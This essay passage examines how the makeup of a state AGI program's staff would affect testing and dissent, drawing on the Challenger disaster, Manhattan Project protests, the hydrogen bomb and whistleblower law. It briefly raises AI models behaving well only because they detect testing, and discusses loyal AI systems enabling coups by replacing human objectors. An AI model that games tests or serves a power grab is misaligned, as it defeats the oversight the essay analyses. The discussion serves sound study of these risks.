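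The signs of trouble with the O-rings were ambiguous. The rings were damaged on some flights but not others, and engineers made repairs that seemed to work, including a heat-resistant putty that Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes as an additional sealant. Tests of an advanced AI model could be just as hard to interpret. A model might behave well because it is safe or because it has detected that it is being tested, and a tester's expectations could easily affect which explanation she prefers.

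Values also matter more when experts have discretion, which is the most likely reason politics affected procurement officers' large and unpredictable contracts much more than their small ones. A program could limit discretion by deciding in advance which test results would stop a deployment. But the staff would still write the tests, and a team eager to deploy might choose ones it expected the model to pass.

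Strong outside review can catch what like-minded staff miss, but only if the reviewers don't depend on those staff for information. NASA had outside safety regulators, but they inspected infrequently and relied on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious. The engineers thought the O-rings were an acceptable risk, so the regulators never heard that the O-rings were a serious problem. Reviewers of a classified AGI program could easily have the same problem, especially if few people outside the program understood the models well enough to run their own tests.

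Experts in a state AGI program would probably have to judge ambiguous evidence, with a lot of discretion and weak outside review. The staff's values could therefore matter more there than in most government work. They would probably matter most in the many small choices made without a director's involvement, and least when a president had publicly committed to a launch date.

### Hawks can be careful too

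A program's makeup would make it more cautious about some risks and less cautious about others, because candidates fear different things. A hawk willing to skip a slow safety test might refuse to work on a model until its weights were secure, because a Chinese spy who stole them could quickly erase the American lead. Nobody has surveyed either type of candidate about these choices, so the following leanings are guesses based on what each type wants.

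| Decision | Security hawk | Safety idealist |
|---|---|---|
| Start the next training run early | Likely to favor it | Likely to oppose it |
| Skip a slow safety test | Often willing | Rarely willing |
| Stop work to fix a security flaw | Willing | Willing |
| Let outside researchers examine the model | Reluctant, because they might leak | Willing, because they might find dangers |
| Give the military an unreliable model | Reluctant, unless a rival is close | Opposed |

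Hawks would also have their own reasons to test models. A system that disobeyed its operators would be a poor weapon, and one that a foreign agent had sabotaged would be worse. Hawks might take safety tests more seriously if the program described them as a way to make sure the United States controlled its own AI, rather than as a way to slow down.

A staff of safety idealists could make mistakes too. Since discussion can make a cautious group more cautious, a panel of idealists might hold back a model that could have found security flaws before an enemy did. Some might also share findings too freely because they want other laboratories to avoid the same dangers.

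Strict security can make testing worse. Suppose six outside reviewers each have a 20 percent chance of noticing a danger that the staff have missed, and a one in 1,000 chance of leaking something serious. Cutting the number of reviewers to two would lower the chance of a leak from 0.6 to 0.2 percent, but also the chance that anyone notices the danger from 74 to 36 percent. A hawk worried mainly about China might consider that a sensible trade-off.

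## Whether such a workforce could still dissent

A researcher who thought a state AGI program was about to do something dangerous could resign or stay and object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and he was particularly interested in how exit can weaken voice. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which kept running badly despite competition from trucks for long-distance freight. He concluded that the trucks had taken the customers who cared most about good service and would have complained the loudest. Losing these customers did little to make the railway improve because it could fall back on public money.

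A state program with guaranteed funding could lose its critics in the same way, and its leaders might then hear fewer complaints as the program got worse.

Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is an attachment that makes people put off leaving. It gives them a reason to try to fix what is wrong, and it makes a threat to resign more alarming. But loyal people can wait too long. Hirschman discussed officials in the Johnson administration who opposed the Vietnam War but hardly ever resigned in protest. An official who believed he was preventing something worse had more reason to stay as the policy became more dangerous.

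### One resignation from Los Alamos

Many Manhattan Project scientists joined to keep Hitler from getting the bomb first. By the end of 1944 they no longer had that reason, so the project is a fair test of who leaves, who objects and who carries on.

Holdren's *Retrospective* says that only one scientist left on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. He was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with the British team. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. When he learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb project, he asked to go home.

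The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat could easily disprove the conversations and dates in it, and the chief conceded that it was worthless. But Rotblat had once broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, which left him vulnerable. The chief told him not to discuss his reasons for leaving with anybody, so he and the head of the British team, James Chadwick, agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

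Because Rotblat had to leave silently, colleagues with similar doubts couldn't learn that he had acted on his. He later gathered their reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Some of these conversations took place long afterward, so people may have remembered their motives as tidier than they were.

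Rotblat refused to give up his Polish citizenship, so Chadwick had to intervene with Groves to get him into the Manhattan Project, the New York Review of Books reports. Strict screening would have kept out the only scientist who quit the project on principle, though one case can't prove that such screening generally keeps out dissenters.

### The protests in Chicago

The strongest protest came from the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, where scientists had built the first nuclear reactor. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how the staff began to discuss the postwar world in 1944. The Army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes, but the younger scientists organized seminars anyway.

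On June 2, 1945, the laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, briefed the staff on the work of the Interim Committee, which was advising the government on the bomb. The briefing led to what the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls a flurry of activity, and within days seven scientists under the physicist James Franck had written a report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and ruin the chance of international control. The scientists wanted the United States to reveal the bomb by demonstrating it in an uninhabited place.

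They were already too late, because the Interim Committee had agreed on June 1 to recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. According to Byers, Compton seems not to have told his staff. He forwarded their report on June 12 with a covering note in which he wrongly claimed that it left out two important considerations. Four days later a panel of four scientists, including Compton and Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

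Leo Szilard, who had helped write the report, then tried a petition. He had helped start the American bomb project by drafting Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945) asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war, and 59 people at the laboratory signed it. He softened it to win more support. The revised version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), accepted that the United States might have to use the bomb if Japan knew the surrender terms in detail and still refused them.

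The final version of Szilard's petition, dated July 17, had 70 signatures including his own. Twenty of the signers were junior scientists or research assistants, though an assistant director and the head of the biology division also signed. Of the seven people who wrote the Franck Report, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed. Some of the others may have disagreed with the petition's wording or preferred to send advice through official channels.

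Also in July, Compton had his colleague Farrington Daniels poll the scientists. Section chiefs showed five options to one person at a time, and each person put the number of their choice in an envelope. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
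| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and don't use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides can cite the results. Eighty-five percent wanted something other than immediate full use, but 61 percent chose one of the two options that began with military action in Japan, and nobody defined a "military demonstration." About a third of the eligible staff didn't vote. Even if all of them had favored immediate use, about 56 percent of the eligible staff would still have wanted to try something else first.

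The ballot also suggested that fewer people were firmly opposed than the petition did. Only 19 people voted for the two options that ruled out military use, yet 59 had signed a petition asking for almost the same thing. Perhaps some signers wanted to record a moral objection but chose a compromise when the ballot offered one. A program's leaders could therefore get quite different impressions of the same staff's views depending on how they asked.

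Truman never saw Szilard's petition. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces its route from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy and to Groves, who didn't send it to the secretary of war until August. The secretary was still in Europe, and his assistant filed it as secret. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* reproduces a letter Groves wrote while the petition was circulating, in which he sought evidence against Szilard from Winston Churchill's science adviser.

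### Why Los Alamos was quieter

Los Alamos produced no comparable report or petition, although its scientists knew better than anyone what the bomb could do. One explanation is that they were busier. Byers notes that Chicago had largely solved its main problems by then, while Los Alamos was racing to finish. The physicist Richard Feynman later admitted that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined. Many also loved the work. In their farewell to Oppenheimer, quoted in a London Review of Books essay, the scientists said they had drawn more satisfaction from the work than their consciences should have allowed.

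Leadership mattered too. In early 1945 Robert Wilson, who headed a research division, put up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget," meaning the bomb. Wilson recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* that Oppenheimer warned him he would get into trouble with military intelligence. Wilson held the meeting anyway, and about 20 people came to a cold building to ask why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Oppenheimer also came and dominated the discussion. He pointed out that countries would soon be founding the United Nations, and the group concluded that they should finish the bomb so that nobody would plan the peace without knowing about it.

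Oppenheimer also helped keep the petition out of Los Alamos. Szilard had asked Edward Teller, a fellow Hungarian there, to circulate it. Teller refused in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), writing that the objections hadn't convinced him and that if they ever did, he would quit working rather than protest. Decades later he said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of helping and that he was ashamed of it. The letter is closer to the events than his later account, but Teller may have written it with other readers in mind.

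Restrictions on communication made it harder for doubters at different sites to find each other. Wilson traveled to Chicago about once a month as a courier and heard people there discuss a demonstration, but he didn't know they had sent the government a formal proposal. Groves's rule that people should know only what their jobs required also kept many workers from knowing they were making a bomb, so they couldn't protest it. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that produced uranium, many people were willing to sign the petition before the military stopped it, according to the Nuclear Museum. The authorities argued that the petition was a security risk because it implied that a usable bomb existed.

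The case for selection is weaker. Los Alamos did recruit people with scruples, including Wilson, who had been a pacifist before the war, and Niels Bohr, whom Wilson called almost the conscience of the project. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, thought the petition was a good idea but assumed that the military had already decided. Nobody polled the Los Alamos staff, so we can't tell whether they disagreed with the Chicago scientists or only said less.

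Selection could still have contributed, because the sites did different kinds of work. At least 12 of the 70 people who signed the final petition worked in biology or health, and they may have thought more about what radiation does to people than someone designing a detonator would. Byers also suggests that Europeans may have trusted governments less than Americans like Compton did. Szilard, Franck and Rotblat were from Europe, but so was Teller, and many Americans agreed with the Franck group.

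A state program that took over a company team, or hired one whole, might get more open dissent than one that recruited the same people separately, because colleagues who already trust each other can raise doubts more safely than strangers can. Oppenheimer recruited Wilson's group of about 20 people from Princeton together, for example, and they arrived with a habit of complaining, even about the lack of sidewalks.

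The most likely reason the two laboratories differed is that Chicago had more time and a director who allowed the protests, whatever he thought of them. If so, a state AGI program could hire a varied staff and still hear little dissent from them during a race.

### A second home for the hydrogen bomb

Signing Szilard's petition probably damaged some careers. The Nuclear Museum reports that few signers could continue in weapons work after the war. Many couldn't get clearance, while others no longer wanted to make weapons. Gene Dannen, who published the petition, found two later government lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the dates they had left the project. He thinks officials used the lists for retaliation. The clearance denials and voluntary departures would both have left the postwar laboratories with staff who were less likely to object.

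The next big dispute began after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the weapons program, considered whether to develop a hydrogen bomb that could obliterate 100 square miles or more, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. It asked for advice from the General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of the committee's nine members met on October 29 and 30.

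All eight committee members opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not developing it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response, though they also called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light." The same report recommended producing more nuclear material and speeding up work on smaller battlefield bombs, so the members' opposition didn't come from a general dislike of weapons. Nor did they argue that the project was impossible, since they thought scientists had a better than even chance of making a hydrogen bomb within five years.

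President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer remained an adviser, but regulations kept him from speaking publicly about it. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at wartime Los Alamos but was now only a consultant there, could say openly that building the bomb would be a terrible error. Yet he later worked on it. According to the London Review of Books, he reasoned that the Soviets would have such a bomb if it was feasible, that somebody else would do the work if he didn't, and that he might be a force for disarmament from inside. He said he had hoped the bomb would prove impossible, and he wrote later that he still felt he had done the wrong thing. The same reasoning could keep a safety idealist in a state AGI program for years.

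Leaving worked better for supporters of the hydrogen bomb. Teller thought Los Alamos was putting too many obstacles in the way, so he left and lobbied for a second weapons laboratory. He met influential military and political officials between November 1951 and the summer of 1952, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In a later interview, Teller recalled that the physicist Ernest Lawrence had encouraged him to argue for the laboratory and promised his full support if Teller got permission. The laboratory opened at Livermore on September 2, 1952, with a modest program at first, according to Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory* (1998).

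Los Alamos built the first hydrogen bomb, and its staff resented news stories that credited Livermore. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, its staff were gleeful when Livermore's first two tests failed, but by 1956 Teller was promising the navy a one-megaton weapon within five years. *Warhead politics*, a thesis on the two laboratories, found that they adopted different strategies though their missions were nearly identical.

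A second laboratory makes it harder for staff to hold up a project by refusing to work on it, because the government can give the job to more willing people. The Pentagon had a similar advantage in 2026, when Anthropic refused its terms and other AI companies accepted them. But competing laboratories also have a reason to look for mistakes in each other's designs. In a state AGI program, a second team with access to the first team's models might find dangers that the first had missed, provided the government didn't reward both teams only for speed.

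### One objector or two

Suppose five insiders know about a dangerous plan, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of objecting. The chance that all five keep quiet is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so the chance of at least one objection is 67 percent. If self-selection and attrition leave people who each have only a 5 percent chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection falls to 23 percent. The program would then need 22 insiders to get back to about 67 percent.

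A lone objector is easy to dismiss as difficult, so whether a second person agrees may matter more. The chance that two or more of the five object is 26 percent in the first case and about 2 percent in the second. If selection makes each person a quarter as likely to object, a joint objection becomes about twelve times less likely.

In practice, people watch each other before deciding. Four insiders might each be willing to support an objection but not to raise it first, so nobody speaks. The Chicago poll partly avoided this problem because nobody had to go first. It took one afternoon, and the organizers kept the questions secret by delivering them in person and destroying the copies. A state AGI program could hold a similar ballot before a major training run or deployment. The ballot would be useful only if the result went to someone outside the program's chain of command, since the petition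 stalled inside one.

Individuals can also decide in advance what would make them leave. Saunders, the former OpenAI researcher, recommends that anyone in a race write down the conditions under which they would stop. If Feynman had written down his reason for joining, he might have noticed sooner that it was gone. Saunders thinks that people who are isolated and unable to trust those in charge should usually just leave. That may be right for one person, but if every cautious researcher followed the advice, the program would lose the people Hirschman thought it most needed to hear from. Saunders had planned to leave quietly to avoid causing problems for colleagues who were staying.

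### What the law protects

American law gives government employees some protection when they report wrongdoing, but much less when they disagree about how much risk to take. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civilian employees who report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It leaves out staff at the CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies. It also doesn't protect someone who gives classified information to the press, so an employee with a security clearance has to use an approved channel, such as an agency's internal watchdog, the inspector general.

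Intelligence staff have a separate route under a 1998 law. An employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible, and can then take it to the intelligence committees of Congress. Urgent concerns include serious abuses and violations of law but exclude differences of opinion about public policy. Suppose a researcher thinks a training run has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and her director accepts that estimate and approves the run. If no law or rule limits such risks, her complaint could look like a difference of opinion.

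The need for a clearance also makes dissent risky, because a researcher who lost hers could no longer do her job. Since 2014 a statute has barred agencies from revoking a clearance to punish a lawful disclosure, but an employee who suspects retaliation has to appeal mainly within the executive branch. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance decision. Contractors' employees have separate protections, so colleagues could have different rights depending on who employed them.

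Protections for staff at private AI companies have other gaps. Many of the dangers they might report break no law, and contracts can also keep them quiet. Saunders points out that under the exit agreements OpenAI used until 2024, the company could have fired a dissenting member of its safety advisory group and then pressed that person to sign away the right to tell anyone why.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. Both bills went to committee. As introduced, the act would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or a failure to deal with a substantial danger to the public, even if no specific law forbids the conduct. Workers could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, and employers couldn't make them waive these rights in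 a contract.

California passed its own law in September 2025. It protects employees of the largest AI developers whose jobs involve assessing or managing critical safety risks, if they warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers about a catastrophic danger. An engineer who noticed the same danger while doing other work might not be protected. A state law would also do little for employees of a federal laboratory. If the government took over a company in California, its safety staff could lose the state protections before they had learned how to use the federal ones.

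The most useful change for a state AGI program might be to write testing rules that turn some disagreements into reports of rule violations. If the rules barred deployment after a failed test, a researcher could report leaders for breaking the rules if they ignored a failure. The formal right to dissent that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed could protect staff in cases the rules don't cover. Neither the rules nor the right would help much if staff thought using them would end their careers.

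### Whose objection would count

Known critics object more often, but leaders learn less from each objection. Hirschman observed that the Johnson administration's in-house doubters became so predictable that their colleagues could discount what they said. Leaders might find it harder to ignore an objection from a patriot who had supported the program for years.

Suppose leaders think there is a 20 percent chance that a plan is dangerous. A known critic objects to 80 percent of dangerous plans and 60 percent of safe ones, while a patriot objects to 30 percent of dangerous plans and 3 percent of safe ones. Leaders should raise their estimate only to 25 percent if the critic objects, but to 71 percent if the patriot does. However, the patriot says nothing about 70 percent of the dangerous plans. A program would do better with both, since the critic would draw attention to problems and the patriot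 could help leaders judge which objections to take most seriously.

Loyalty seems to have given some real dissenters this kind of credibility. *Listen Closely*, Adelman's essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Hirschman's book, begins with General James Mattis, who served as President Trump's defense secretary for two years despite profound disagreements and then resigned. Few people could dismiss a retired Marine general as someone who disliked the military. The 1949 committee had a similar advantage, because its members had helped build the atomic bomb and were recommending more atomic bombs.

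A secure career can also make it easier to dissent. Szilard had an international reputation and was relatively unharmed by Groves's investigation, whereas the petition's junior signers had little protection. In a state AGI program, a permanent civil servant might be able to object when someone on a temporary contract couldn't. The people with the worst job prospects elsewhere would have the most to lose by objecting, even if they were the least attached to the program's mission.

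Relying on patriots to dissent has two problems. Many Los Alamos scientists believed that in a democracy they had no right to dictate how elected leaders used their work, and a patriot might believe this more firmly than anyone. People who dissent can also lose the security that lets them do so. In 1954 the government withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance, partly because he had opposed the crash program for the hydrogen bomb. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to start moving civil servants who influence policy into a category that makes them easier to dismiss. Even if technical staff are not in that category, officials who could pass on their warnings might be.

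### When AI does the work

A leader who wants to do something dangerous or illegal has usually needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can resign or leak a plan. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems could do those jobs and were loyal to the leader, they could replace anyone who refused. The paper is mainly about small groups seizing power, but its argument also applies to an AGI program that used AI to do most of its own research.

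Selection would matter more if AI replaced staff. In a large workforce, somebody will probably object even if most people are reluctant to. With fewer human insiders, whether anyone objects depends more on each person's willingness to do so.

| Human insiders | At least one objects, if each has a 20% chance | At least one objects, if each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
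| 20 | 99% | 64% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |

The two columns differ most, by about 50 percentage points, when eight or nine people know about the plan. If only one or two know, probably no one would object, even if the program had hired people who were fairly willing to speak up. Careful hiring can only partly make up for having fewer people.

These figures measure whether somebody objects, but not whether the objection stops anything. In a program of 300 people who do the work themselves, 60 refusals could delay a training run for months. If five people supervise AI systems that do the work, the run may start on time even if one of them refuses. Her objection would matter only if she had formal power to stop the run or could warn somebody who did. Access to an inspector general or Congress could give the remaining staff more influence than withholding their labor.

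Who joined the program would also affect what its AI systems were willing to do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and check them for hidden loyalties. Whoever wrote a system's instructions could have far more influence than an ordinary employee, because thousands of copies might follow them. If a safety idealist trained the systems to refuse certain orders, the systems could keep refusing after she resigned, unless her successors retrained them.
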